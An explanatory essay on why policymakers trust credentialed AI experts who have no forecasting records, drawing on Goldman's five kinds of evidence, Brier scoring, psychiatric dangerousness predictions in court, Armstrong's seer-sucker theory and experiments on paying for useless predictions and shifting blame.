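# Why policymakers rely on credentialed AI experts who have no forecasting track record

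## Credentials, track records and how predictions are scored

Governments mostly choose their expert advisers on artificial intelligence (AI) by credentials, such as the posts they hold, the prizes they have won and the papers they have published. Credentials show a person's standing in a field, but not how often their predictions have been right. A track record is the scored accuracy of a person's past predictions, each stated clearly enough for someone else to check.

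The difference matters most when eminent people disagree. On 28 September 2026 more than twenty researchers warned that AI systems able to do AI research might set off an "intelligence explosion", with years of progress in months or less. Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. Their summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, urgently calls on heads of government to prepare and reports that some experts think AI research could be fully automated within the next few years. Two weeks later LeCun told journalists in Seoul that AI advances gradually, field by field, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, as 박 (2026) reports in the Korean-language *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Forlini (2026)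 points out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply worried.

On 5 October 2026, former AI company insiders told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. A council member with no training in machine learning has to decide how much weight to give each of these people.

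### Three jobs of an expert

An adviser can explain how something works, assess how things stand now, or predict how they will change. People often do all three in one document, as Hinton and others do in the September paper. They explain that companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so a research workforce of thousands could grow by the equivalent of millions, and that workforce could then help build better successors. They assess the present by citing Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also make cautious predictions. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports their view that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could take over months-long research projects by mid-2028.

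A track record here means a record of predictions. Someone may understand very well how neural networks learn and still be poor at predicting what companies will have built by 2029. The three researchers who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's systems, had backed neural networks when much of their field had not, which could count as a kind of prediction. But it was a single prediction that all three made, so a legislator can't use it to decide which of them to believe now.

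### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, put the legislator's problem in its standard philosophical form. A novice hears two putative experts contradict each other and cannot settle the matter from personal knowledge. Can the novice still have good grounds for trusting one over the other? Goldman defines an expert by truth: someone with a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, whether or not they are right. Goldman then lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

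- the arguments the rivals give
- the agreement of other experts with one side
- appraisals of the rivals by third parties, which include credentials
- the rivals' interests and biases
- their past records

Policymakers can start by judging experts' arguments, but they have no way to check much of what specialists assert. Goldman calls such claims "esoteric". Almost no one on a city council, for example, can check a claim about whether AI researchers will run into diminishing returns. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a real but delicate sign of greater expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

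Counting heads looks safer than judging arguments, and Goldman shows with a little probability why it may not be. Suppose expert X is twice as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing X should then double the odds a novice gives to the claim. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

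If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, the ratio is 2, and their two opinions together raise the odds fourfold. The twenty-odd names on the September paper therefore carry less weight than twenty independent opinions would. How much less depends on how independently the signatories reached their views, which an outsider can hardly see. On the other side, LeCun is joined by Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning whom the journal *Science* described as the most influential computer scientist. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*.

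Credentials are also a form of agreement among experts. Goldman argues that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods, and know the propositions, that the authorities themselves consider fundamental. A degree or prize therefore shows a novice that other experts approve of its holder, which is good evidence of competence if those experts are competent. A prize doesn't help the novice choose between two rivals who both hold it.

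Outsiders can more easily see experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those paid for by drug companies. In the AI dispute, though, both sides have interests. Pachocki works for OpenAI and another signatory, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, although the signatories wrote in a personal capacity. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a company betting that the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand the physical world, not from larger language models. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he made the same prediction to the Seoul audience. It is also unclear whether talk of extinction helps or hurts AI companies. Some people suspect it is advertising, but LeCun told Forlini that it was the worst marketing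 campaign one could imagine.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices who cannot judge a claim when it is made can sometimes check it later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone makes many such claims and is repeatedly right, the novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person must have some way of knowing that the novice lacks. Luck becomes an implausible explanation as the successes mount up, particularly if each question had many possible answers.

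Track records also support the other kinds of evidence. If novices can check a few experts directly, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts train or vouch for. On this account, much of a credential's value comes from a chain of certifiers that leads back to people whose answers others have checked. Medicine and engineering have many such people, because others can see whether patients recover and bridges stand. It is much less clear who those people would be for predictions about AI.

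Goldman acknowledges that novices only occasionally know the track records of the experts they hear, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look them up. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critical reply published in 2024, goes further and questions the whole approach of resolving disagreements between experts by rating the people who testify. A legislature is better placed than a juror because it has staff and months of time, and it can ask witnesses any question it likes.

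### Why records are hard to use in AI

Asking experts for their track records may not produce much, because few claims about the future of AI can later be marked right or wrong. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed scenario of the coming years to show what a concrete forecast would look like. When they published it, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-writers complained that claims about AI's future are "often frustratingly vague". Seven months later they had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), but that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it. A reader who took the title as a flat prediction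 would mark the forecast wrong on 1 January 2028 if AGI had not arrived, even though Kokotajlo and the others had not made that prediction.

The September warning is even harder to score. Its signatories call an intelligence explosion far from certain and say that shortages of computing power and slow training runs are among the things that could prevent it (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). This is honest and may be all a planner needs, but without a probability and a date, neither an explosion nor its absence would show that the signatories had judged badly. LeCun's claim, "cannot happen", is as definite as a forecast can be. Because it has no end date, though, events could refute it but never conclusively confirm it.

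Forecasts about advanced AI can also take too long to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for decision-makers, found that central estimates for AGI from several methods cluster in the 2030s, which is too late to help anyone voting on a bill in 2026. Forecasts of human extinction could never be scored if extinction happened, because nobody would be left to score them. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

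Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by asking narrower questions that can be settled sooner, and tournaments since 2022 have begun to supply some answers. Still, few forecasting questions about AI have known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a typical open question, which is whether AI will make as much progress in two years, at some point in the next few years, as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot study, forecasting experts who specialise in AI gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments on mostly geopolitical and economic questions, gave it 8%.

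### Scoring a prediction

Once a question has an answer, the usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the gap. The score is the average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

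Suppose two advisers, Adams and Brook, each give a legislator a probability of "yes" for each of five questions that will be resolved within a year.

| Question | Answer | Adams | Adams's squared gap | Brook | Brook's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system pass a named engineering exam? | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Will the price of a named AI service halve? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
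| Will the regulator receive over 100 incident reports? | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Will the state's largest insurer stop covering AI systems? | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Will a free model match a named commercial one? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| **Total** | | | **0.9275** | | **0.62** |

Dividing by five gives Adams a Brier score of 0.186 and Brook 0.124, so Brook did better. Both advisers leaned the same way on every question and were right on four, and Adams scored better than Brook on each of those four. Brook came out ahead because Adams was almost certain about the incident reports and was wrong. That mistake added 0.9025 to Adams's total, more than Brook's total for all five questions. A legislator who had only met the two advisers in a hearing might well have preferred Adams, who sounded more certain.

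Squaring the error also gives advisers a reason to report the probability they believe. If an adviser believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The adviser cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so exaggeration and excessive caution both increase the expected penalty.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Adams was on average 93% confident in the side he favoured and was right 80% of the time, which suggests overconfidence. Brook was on average 72% confident and also right 80% of the time, so was a little underconfident. A well-calibrated forecast is not always useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but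 does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

Five questions are far too few to judge either adviser. Even if Adams's probabilities had been exactly right, and the questions independent, the less likely outcome would have occurred at least once about 31% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). The same problem arises with real forecasts on the pilot question about faster progress. If the speed-up happens, the AI specialists' median will score 0.64 and the superforecasters' 0.85. If it does not, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.006. One group will come out ahead either way, but the result won't show much about whose judgement was better, since events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen. A useful record needs dozens of questions, and the advisers being compared must answer the same ones,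 because anybody can score well by choosing easy questions.

Policymakers could learn something about their advisers' accuracy, though it would take work and some patience. The common complaint is that they do not try, and instead accept claims about AI because of who makes them, without judging the reasons or looking at anyone's record. This would fit the "seer-sucker theory" that the forecasting scholar J. Scott Armstrong put forward in 1980, which holds that people go on paying for expert predictions however much evidence shows that they do not work. But policymakers may not be deferring to experts, and they may not be overlooking records. An official who makes a decision and then finds a professor to endorse it is not deferring, though it looks that way from the outside. A committee that never asks for a record may have ignored one, or no record may have existed.

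## Psychiatrists who predicted dangerousness in court

Armstrong thought people may keep paying for poor predictions to protect themselves from blame. His main example came from New York State, where judges nearly always accepted psychiatrists' assessments of how dangerous a defendant was.

### New York's dangerousness rulings

From September 1971 to April 1974, New York law required psychiatrists to predict whether each defendant who was indicted for a felony and found unfit for trial by a court would be dangerous. A judge then ruled on dangerousness, and the ruling determined whether the prison department or the mental health department could hold the defendant. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza, researchers at the mental health department, followed the 257 men who went through this procedure in its first year.

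Psychiatrists called 154 of the men dangerous and 103 not dangerous. Steadman and Cocozza (1975), in *Dangerous and Non-Dangerous Incompetent Defendants*, found that the two groups had very similar backgrounds. Men in both were about 31 years old on average, with about four earlier arrests and two earlier convictions. Only the current charge differed clearly between the groups. Psychiatrists judged 83% of the men accused of the most serious class of felony to be dangerous, and 51% of the others. Yet Cocozza and Steadman (1978), in *Prediction in Psychiatry*, found that only 11.5% of the reasons psychiatrists gave for a finding of dangerousness referred to the charge. Most referred to mental illness or antisocial behaviour. The courts accepted the psychiatrists' recommendations in 86.7% of cases.

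The researchers then compared what the men did up to September 1974.

| | Called dangerous | Called not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assaulted someone in the first hospital | 42% | 36% |
| Arrested again | 49% | 54% |
| Arrested again for a violent offence | 14% | 16% |

The gap in hospital assaults is small enough to be due to chance, and the men called dangerous were arrested less often than the others. Arrest and hospital records miss a lot of violence. The men called dangerous also spent longer in hospital at first (an average of 46 weeks, against 37), which may have affected how they behaved later. Still, if the psychiatrists could pick out violent men, the difference should have been much larger.

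It is less clear why the judges accepted the psychiatrists' advice. Cocozza and Steadman suggested something like a belief in magic, in which the specialist's secret knowledge can control the unpredictable. Armstrong added that the advice seemed to relieve the court of further responsibility. The 87% acceptance rate fits both explanations, but it also fits the possibility that many judges, who knew the charges too, decided without help that a man accused of murder was dangerous.

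Those judges also had little evidence to ignore, because around 1970 there was almost no research on whether psychiatrists could predict violence, as Steadman (2000) recalls in *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*. Research appeared within a few years, and by the end of the 1970s anyone who wanted to know how well psychiatrists forecast violence could find out. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1966, New York had moved 967 patients out of maximum-security hospitals, although two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous. Steadman's team concluded that about four of these patients had turned out not to be assaultive for every one who had. Only 3% were violent enough to go back to maximum security, according to Marquart, Ekland-Olson and Sorensen (1989), in *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*. Pennsylvania had to release 586 similar patients after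 another court case, and 14% of them assaulted someone in the community within four years.

### Barefoot v. Estelle

In November 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. The same jury then had to decide whether he would probably commit further violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. If the jurors answered yes, and also found that the killing was deliberate, Texas law required a death sentence.

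The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to, as Justice Harry Blackmun noted in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). The prosecutors described Barefoot to them in a long hypothetical question that covered four convictions for nonviolent offences, a bad reputation, an escape in New Mexico and the murder itself. Holbrook said "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" that such a man would probably commit more violence. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

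Grigson told the jury he had examined between thirty and forty thousand people. Holbrook said he had taken a post in the Texas prison system partly to observe people he had evaluated and be certain his opinions had been accurate. This comes close to claiming a track record, but Blackmun's detailed account of the testimony includes no figure for how often either psychiatrist had been right. When the defence raised the studies of psychiatrists' predictions, Grigson replied that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted them and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The jury decided on a death sentence after an hour.

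The association then filed a brief supporting Barefoot, which told the Supreme Court that about two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong and that psychiatrists had no special skill in making them. The justices upheld the death sentence six to three. Justice Byron White, for the majority, wrote that excluding psychiatrists would be like asking the Court to "disinvent the wheel". He reasoned that if jurors may predict dangerousness, it makes little sense to stop them from hearing psychiatrists on the same question. He added that the defence could cross-examine and call its own experts, and jurors could sort good evidence from bad. White did not dispute the error rate, and observed that nobody was saying psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". He also pointed out that courts regularly accepted these witnesses as qualified, but whether psychiatrists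 were qualified to predict dangerousness was the question in dispute.

Blackmun answered that a layperson with the relevant statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist, and that jurors tend to accept scientific testimony uncritically. The trial partly supports him, since defence counsel cross-examined without success. However, the defence called no expert of its own, although Texas law allowed $500 for investigation and expert witnesses when a defendant could not pay. White could therefore say that the adversary system had never been fully tested.

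A prediction that is wrong two times in three can still be useful. Suppose one in ten comparable prisoners would commit violence. If one in three of those a psychiatrist called dangerous did so, the psychiatrist would have found a group with more than three times the usual risk. Comparing the people psychiatrists call dangerous with those they do not is therefore more informative than the error rate alone, and in New York that comparison had shown almost no difference. Even if the one-in-three chance was real, it was far lower than the chance Grigson had given the jury.

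Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Perlin's *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (2024) calls the ruling in Barefoot's case the most harshly criticised decision on criminal procedure in modern history.

### What became of people whom juries called dangerous

The prediction about Barefoot was never properly tested, but appeal courts and commutations removed many other Texas prisoners from death row, often because of errors in jury selection. Marquart and colleagues traced 92 of these prisoners, all of whom juries had predicted would continue to be violent. They compared them with 107 men also convicted of capital murder, whose juries had not made that prediction.

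The men from death row spent an average of just over six years among ordinary prisoners. They committed serious violent offences against prison rules at a rate of 1.6 per 100 men a year, compared with 2.6 for the other murderers and 11.7 for Texas prisoners as a whole. Two of the 92 killed again, one in prison and one after release. The first, Noe Beltran, had left death row because an appeal court found too little evidence that he was dangerous. Randall Dale Adams, by contrast, went to death row after Grigson called him an "extreme sociopath". He left prison after another man confessed to the murder. As of 2004, he had stayed out of trouble since his release, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Texas Study Challenges 'Violent Behavior' Predictions*.

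Prison limits what violent people can do, so a nonviolent record there does not show that someone would have been harmless outside. In several of these trials, though, Grigson testified that the defendant would be dangerous even in prison, and prison records can be used to check that prediction. The study is a weaker test of psychiatrists in particular, because jurors also heard about the crime and the defendant's past.

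*Deadly Speculation* (2004), a Texas Defender Service report, covers 155 prisoners whom the state's experts had predicted would be dangerous. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary, 8 of them (5%) had committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid, 31 had no disciplinary record, and none had killed again. The Defender Service represents people facing execution, and it counted only serious assaults, so its claim that the experts were wrong 95% of the time is the harshest reading of the records. On that reading, if the experts had meant their predictions as certainties, their Brier score would be 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Giving each prisoner a 5% chance would have scored about 0.05, though nobody could have been sure of that figure beforehand.

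Juries in Oregon predicted violence no better than those in Texas. Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham followed 115 Oregon prisoners for an average of 15 years and found no relation between jurors' predictions and which prisoners became violent (*Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*).

Few of the experts saw such results, and those who changed their minds could be too late to stop an execution. The Marshall Project's *future dangerousness* page lists the case of Ramiro Gonzales, who was sent to death row partly because of a doctor's testimony. The doctor later decided that he was not a threat to society, but Texas executed Gonzales in 2024.

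Researchers did learn from checking predictions. Steadman describes a study in which interviewers saw 939 psychiatric patients every ten weeks after discharge. The team estimated patients' risk instead of labeling them dangerous or not, and used a sequence of questions to sort them into groups. Within 20 weeks, about 45% of patients in the high-risk groups had been violent, compared with 5% in the low-risk groups. The team had built the method on these same patients, so it still needed testing on new ones, and Steadman admitted that research had so far given ordinary clinicians little they could use. Even so, psychiatrists' poor record in the 1970s does not show that violence is impossible to forecast.

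### The evidence for the seer-sucker theory

In *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, Armstrong (1980) used the New York courts as one example in a much wider argument that expertise beyond a minimal level hardly helps anyone forecast change. He drew this as a curve of accuracy against expertise, which climbs steeply at first, since knowing a little is better than knowing nothing, and then goes flat. A dotted line shows that accuracy might fall among the most expert. In a shorter version the next year, he said an introductory course would be enough to reach the flat part.

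Most of his evidence came from finance. In 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles checked 255 editorials by William Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal* with a reputation as a successful forecaster. Hamilton predicted 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929 and was right about 45 of them. Cowles also found that the share choices of 20 insurance companies, and the advice of 16 financial services and 24 publications, did slightly worse than the market average.

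Armstrong cited a psychology study in which people listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill in personality tests. Those with doctorates did no better than trainees, though both did better than undergraduates. In another study, twelve health professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital. Between 63% and 86% of their answers were right, and the more experienced professionals were no more accurate.

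Armstrong also reported results that favored experts. In 1976 George Wise examined 1,556 predictions about social, technological, economic and political change, published in the United States between 1890 and 1940, and found that people with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders. In a 1950 study of 26 scientists forecasting 123 events, expertise gave a small advantage, and sportswriters predicted football scores slightly better than academics did. Armstrong concluded that such gains were too small to justify trusting any single expert. His best-known advice was "Don't hire the best expert, hire the cheapest expert." He also advised using at least three independent experts, preferably six to ten, and looking for people with no stake in the matter.

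Armstrong suggested that knowing more might make people worse forecasters because of how they test their ideas. The psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Only about a quarter found it, because most guessed something like "add two each time" and proposed only sets that fitted their guess. Armstrong argued that people who feel more expert are even less likely to look for evidence against their views.

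The case as a whole is weaker than the slogan suggests. Armstrong was writing for a magazine and did not say how he searched for studies or chose which to include. It is also unusually hard for experts to show an advantage in stock markets, because prices already reflect what other informed people think. A professional who cannot beat the market may still know far more than a novice about next year's technology. Some of the psychology studies concern the present more than the future, and Armstrong himself said that experts are useful for assessing current conditions. One of these studies asked people to tell psychiatric patients from other people by looking at their paintings. Wise's study is the closest to predictions about AI, and it found a small advantage for people who knew the field.

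The gap between 63% and 86% in the hospital study suggests that some of the professionals may have been consistently better than others, even though experience did not reveal which. Armstrong passed over this possibility. If so, it would make sense to pick the people with the best scores instead of the cheapest. Armstrong did list previous success among the kinds of expertise that failed to predict accuracy, but Hamilton, the clearest case he described, had a reputation for success that Cowles's count did not support, so his case is weak evidence about forecasters with good scores. Philip Tetlock's later study of political experts tested Armstrong's general idea on far more predictions.

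Armstrong wrote that further studies might show his theory did not apply everywhere, and that nobody knew the conditions under which it held. Given that uncertainty, he wanted experts to prove that their expertise helps in a given area, which seems reasonable even if the curve is wrong.

### Following the expert as protection from blame

Armstrong explained the continuing demand by arguing that a client who has called in the best expert available avoids blame if the forecast fails. This protection, called accountability cover, applies whether or not the expert is right.

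| | The decision turns out well | The decision turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The official followed the expert** | Some credit, shared with the expert | Limited blame, since the official took the best advice available |
| **The official ignored the expert** | Little extra credit, as few people notice a disaster that did not happen | Heavy blame, since the warning was on file |

Suppose an official gets 10 units of blame for a bad result after ignoring an expert's advice and 2 units after following it. Suppose also that the advice is poor, so following it leads to a bad result 20% of the time and ignoring it 10% of the time. The official's expected blame is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for following the advice and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for ignoring it. The official does better by following it, although this makes a bad result twice as likely for the public. With these made-up numbers, following the advice carries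 less expected blame until it is five times as likely as ignoring it to lead to a bad result.

If a judge releases someone whom a psychiatrist called dangerous and that person kills, everyone can see the mistake, but hardly anyone will ever know if the judge keeps a harmless person locked up. Blackmun noted that psychiatrists may also be pushed towards predicting violence by fear of being responsible for a violent person's release. A judge who relies on a psychiatrist's warning may therefore be relying on the psychiatrist's own fear of blame. Jurors can shift responsibility too. According to *A Shortcut to Death*, a law review article on the Texas statute, jurors in capital cases often feel a moral distance between themselves and the decision.

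Unlike Armstrong's version, this account explains why credentials matter more than scores. After a disaster, an official has to justify the choice of adviser to journalists, voters or an inquiry. Most of these people immediately understand a professorship or a major prize, but few would know how to interpret a Brier score. An official who wants protection from blame also has a reason not to ask for a track record, because if it turns out to be poor, following the expert is no longer a good excuse.

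The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. One of the strategies he listed is passing a hard decision to someone else. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) divides blame avoidance into managing the story, moving formal responsibility to other people, and following procedures that leave little room for personal judgement. Taking expert advice most closely resembles following procedures. The official still signs the decision, but can say that any careful person would have done the same. Researchers have tested in laboratory experiments whether observers blame such an official less.

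The same wish to avoid blame does not always lead officials to follow expert advice. If equally eminent experts disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do about AI, an official can find cover for either choice and is free to pick the expert who supports a decision already made. Armstrong described a case in which officials did not defer to experts. Forecasters estimated how many beds six Michigan hospitals would need, and the administrators were satisfied only when the forecasts matched what they already believed. Otherwise they used their own figures, which were higher than the experts' at five of the six hospitals, and ended up with 50% too many beds. Avoiding blame can explain the behavior of New York's judges, but it had little to do with the administrators' choice to ignore the advice, which may have been a matter of simple preference.

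### Daubert and the known error rate

Ten years after *Barefoot*, the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) that federal judges must check whether scientific testimony rests on a reliable method before a jury hears it. Justice Blackmun, who had dissented in *Barefoot*, wrote the opinion. The case involved two families who claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The justices suggested that judges consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

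Daubert did not overturn Barefoot, because Blackmun's opinion interpreted the federal rules of evidence, whereas White's had held only that the Constitution did not forbid the psychiatrists' testimony. States were free to set their own standards for their courts, which hear most capital cases. In 1999 the justices extended Daubert to all kinds of expert testimony but let judges decide which of Daubert's questions were useful in a given case, so a judge may admit a witness whose error rate is unknown.

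In *Billie Wayne Coble v. The State of Texas* (2010), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals ruled that a trial court should not have admitted a psychiatrist's prediction that Coble, who had murdered his wife's parents and brother, would be dangerous. The psychiatrist, Richard Coons, had used his own method and had never checked whether his earlier predictions came true. The judges still upheld the death sentence because they thought the error had made no difference to the jury. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the American Civil Liberties Union asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, but the justices declined. Texas executed Coble in 2019.

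Elsewhere, Daubert's effect was uneven. A RAND study of federal civil cases by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, published in 2001, found that judges examined expert evidence more closely after Daubert and, for some years, rejected more of it. The same year, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues reported a survey of 400 state trial judges. Most approved of judges screening scientific evidence, but only 4% showed that they clearly understood what an error rate was. Lawyers could use Daubert to ask experts about their error rates, and sometimes this worked, but many judges didn't understand error rates well enough to use the answers.

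Legislatures lack even this rule. A committee can invite anyone to testify, and nobody has to show beforehand that the witness's method is reliable. No opposing lawyer cross-examines the witness, and members do not have to ask how often the witness's earlier predictions came true.

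## Experiments on buying predictions and shifting blame

The New York judges may have believed the psychiatrists, wanted protection from blame or simply agreed with them, and court records can't show which. Experimenters can separate these explanations better, because they control what people know about an adviser and whether anyone can punish a bad decision.

### Paying for coin-flip predictions

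Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, so a prediction of one is worth nothing. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested whether people would buy one anyway. They had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five tosses. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer tossed each time, to rule out a trick coin. Five numbered envelopes on each student's desk held predictions of the five results. Students started with 100 tokens in Thailand and 300 in Singapore, and before each toss they could pay 10 to open that round's envelope. Those who didn't pay opened it free afterwards, so everyone could see whether the prediction had been right.

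The experimenters had divided the predictions between heads and tails, so whatever the coin did, about half the students would see a correct prediction in the first round, about a quarter would see two in a row, and so on. 23 students saw four correct predictions in a row. The British magician Derren Brown used the same method on television in 2008 to give one person six winning horse-racing tips.

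Powdthavee and Riyanto excluded the 55 students who bought a prediction before seeing any results. Of the others, about 9% bought one after a single correct prediction and 43% after four. Between 1% and 4% bought one when their earlier predictions had been a mix of right and wrong. Most buyers followed the prediction when they bet, and in the last three rounds they staked roughly 27% to 51% more than non-buyers. Students who did well on a test of probability were about as likely as the rest to be swayed by a streak of correct predictions.

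The 43% represents ten students at most, and some of them may have reasoned quite well. Goldman argued that a run of successes makes luck an implausible explanation, and a student could suspect that the experimenters somehow knew the results. If a student initially gave this a 1% chance, four correct predictions should raise it to about 14%, because they would be certain if the suspicion were right and would happen by luck one time in sixteen. The next prediction would then have a 57% chance of being right. Since a winning bet paid double, the prediction would be worth its price to anyone who planned to stake more than about 72 tokens. But when the experimenters asked the Singapore students why they had bought, most of those with a long streak mentioned the accuracy of the earlier predictions and said nothing about trickery.

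In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students in Singapore, registering their hypotheses in advance. In the original version, 22% of students bought a prediction after two correct ones, 27% after three and 36% after four. Another group first saw a diagram of how the experimenters had divided the predictions among the students. Of these students, 12% bought after three correct predictions and 16% after four, and the estimated effect of three correct predictions was close to zero.

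The explanation worked less well when students had to give their 10 points to a charity to see the prediction. Among those who knew how the predictions had been divided, 32% still donated after three correct predictions and 45% after four. Some may have cared more about the charity than the prediction, since half the students in the charity groups donated at least once. The last-round figures are also uncertain, because only 44 of the 750 students saw four correct predictions, about eleven in each group.

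Neither experiment can show deference to credentials, because the students did not know who had made the predictions. The results also fit poorly with the seer-sucker theory. The students mostly paid when the predictions seemed to have worked and rarely when the record was mixed. In the first experiment, those who bought a wrong prediction and lost their bet were less likely to buy again. The students were wrong to trust a record of four tosses. People make the same mistake outside the laboratory. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese lottery in which players paid commission to copy the numbers of previous winners.

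A forecaster's perfect record could mislead an official in the same way. If a thousand people each answered ten yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin, on average about one would get all ten right. That person would probably get more invitations to testify than the others. To judge such a record, a committee needs to know how many other people made predictions.

### Sharing responsibility and shifting blame

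Powdthavee and Riyanto also suggested that some students may have bought predictions so that, if they lost, they could blame the envelope. Harvey and Fischer had already looked for this motive in *Taking advice* (1997). They gave people a low, medium or high level of training in a task where some judgements mattered more than others, then stopped giving them feedback and offered them advice. Everyone took more advice from people more experienced than themselves, as they would if they wanted to be accurate. But even the experienced took some advice from novices, and on the most important judgements they took about twice as much advice. Harvey and Fischer thought participants were sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious, but participants may just have tried harder when more was at stake, which would also fit the pattern.

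Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame more directly in *Shifting the Blame* by letting students in Zurich pay to punish each other. In groups of four, one student decided how to divide 20 points. The decision-maker could give everyone five, or take nine, give nine to a partner and leave one each for the other two. The decision-maker could also let the partner choose, and the partner gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two remaining students, chosen at random, could then give up a point to remove up to seven points from the others.

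In one variant, the decision-maker could leave the choice to a die roll instead of the partner. In another, the decision-maker could not choose the unfair split directly, but could still leave the choice to the partner. The table shows the average number of points removed after an unfair split.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Taken from the decision-maker | Taken from the partner |
|---|---|---|
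| The decision-maker | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The partner | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The partner, when the decision-maker could not choose it directly | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Passing the choice on removed more than two-thirds of the decision-maker's punishment. Decision-makers seem to have expected this, since 17% passed the choice on when nobody could punish them and 56% did when someone could. Passing it on also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split. When other students played the game ten times, the share who passed the choice on rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The punishers did not learn to blame the decision-makers more.

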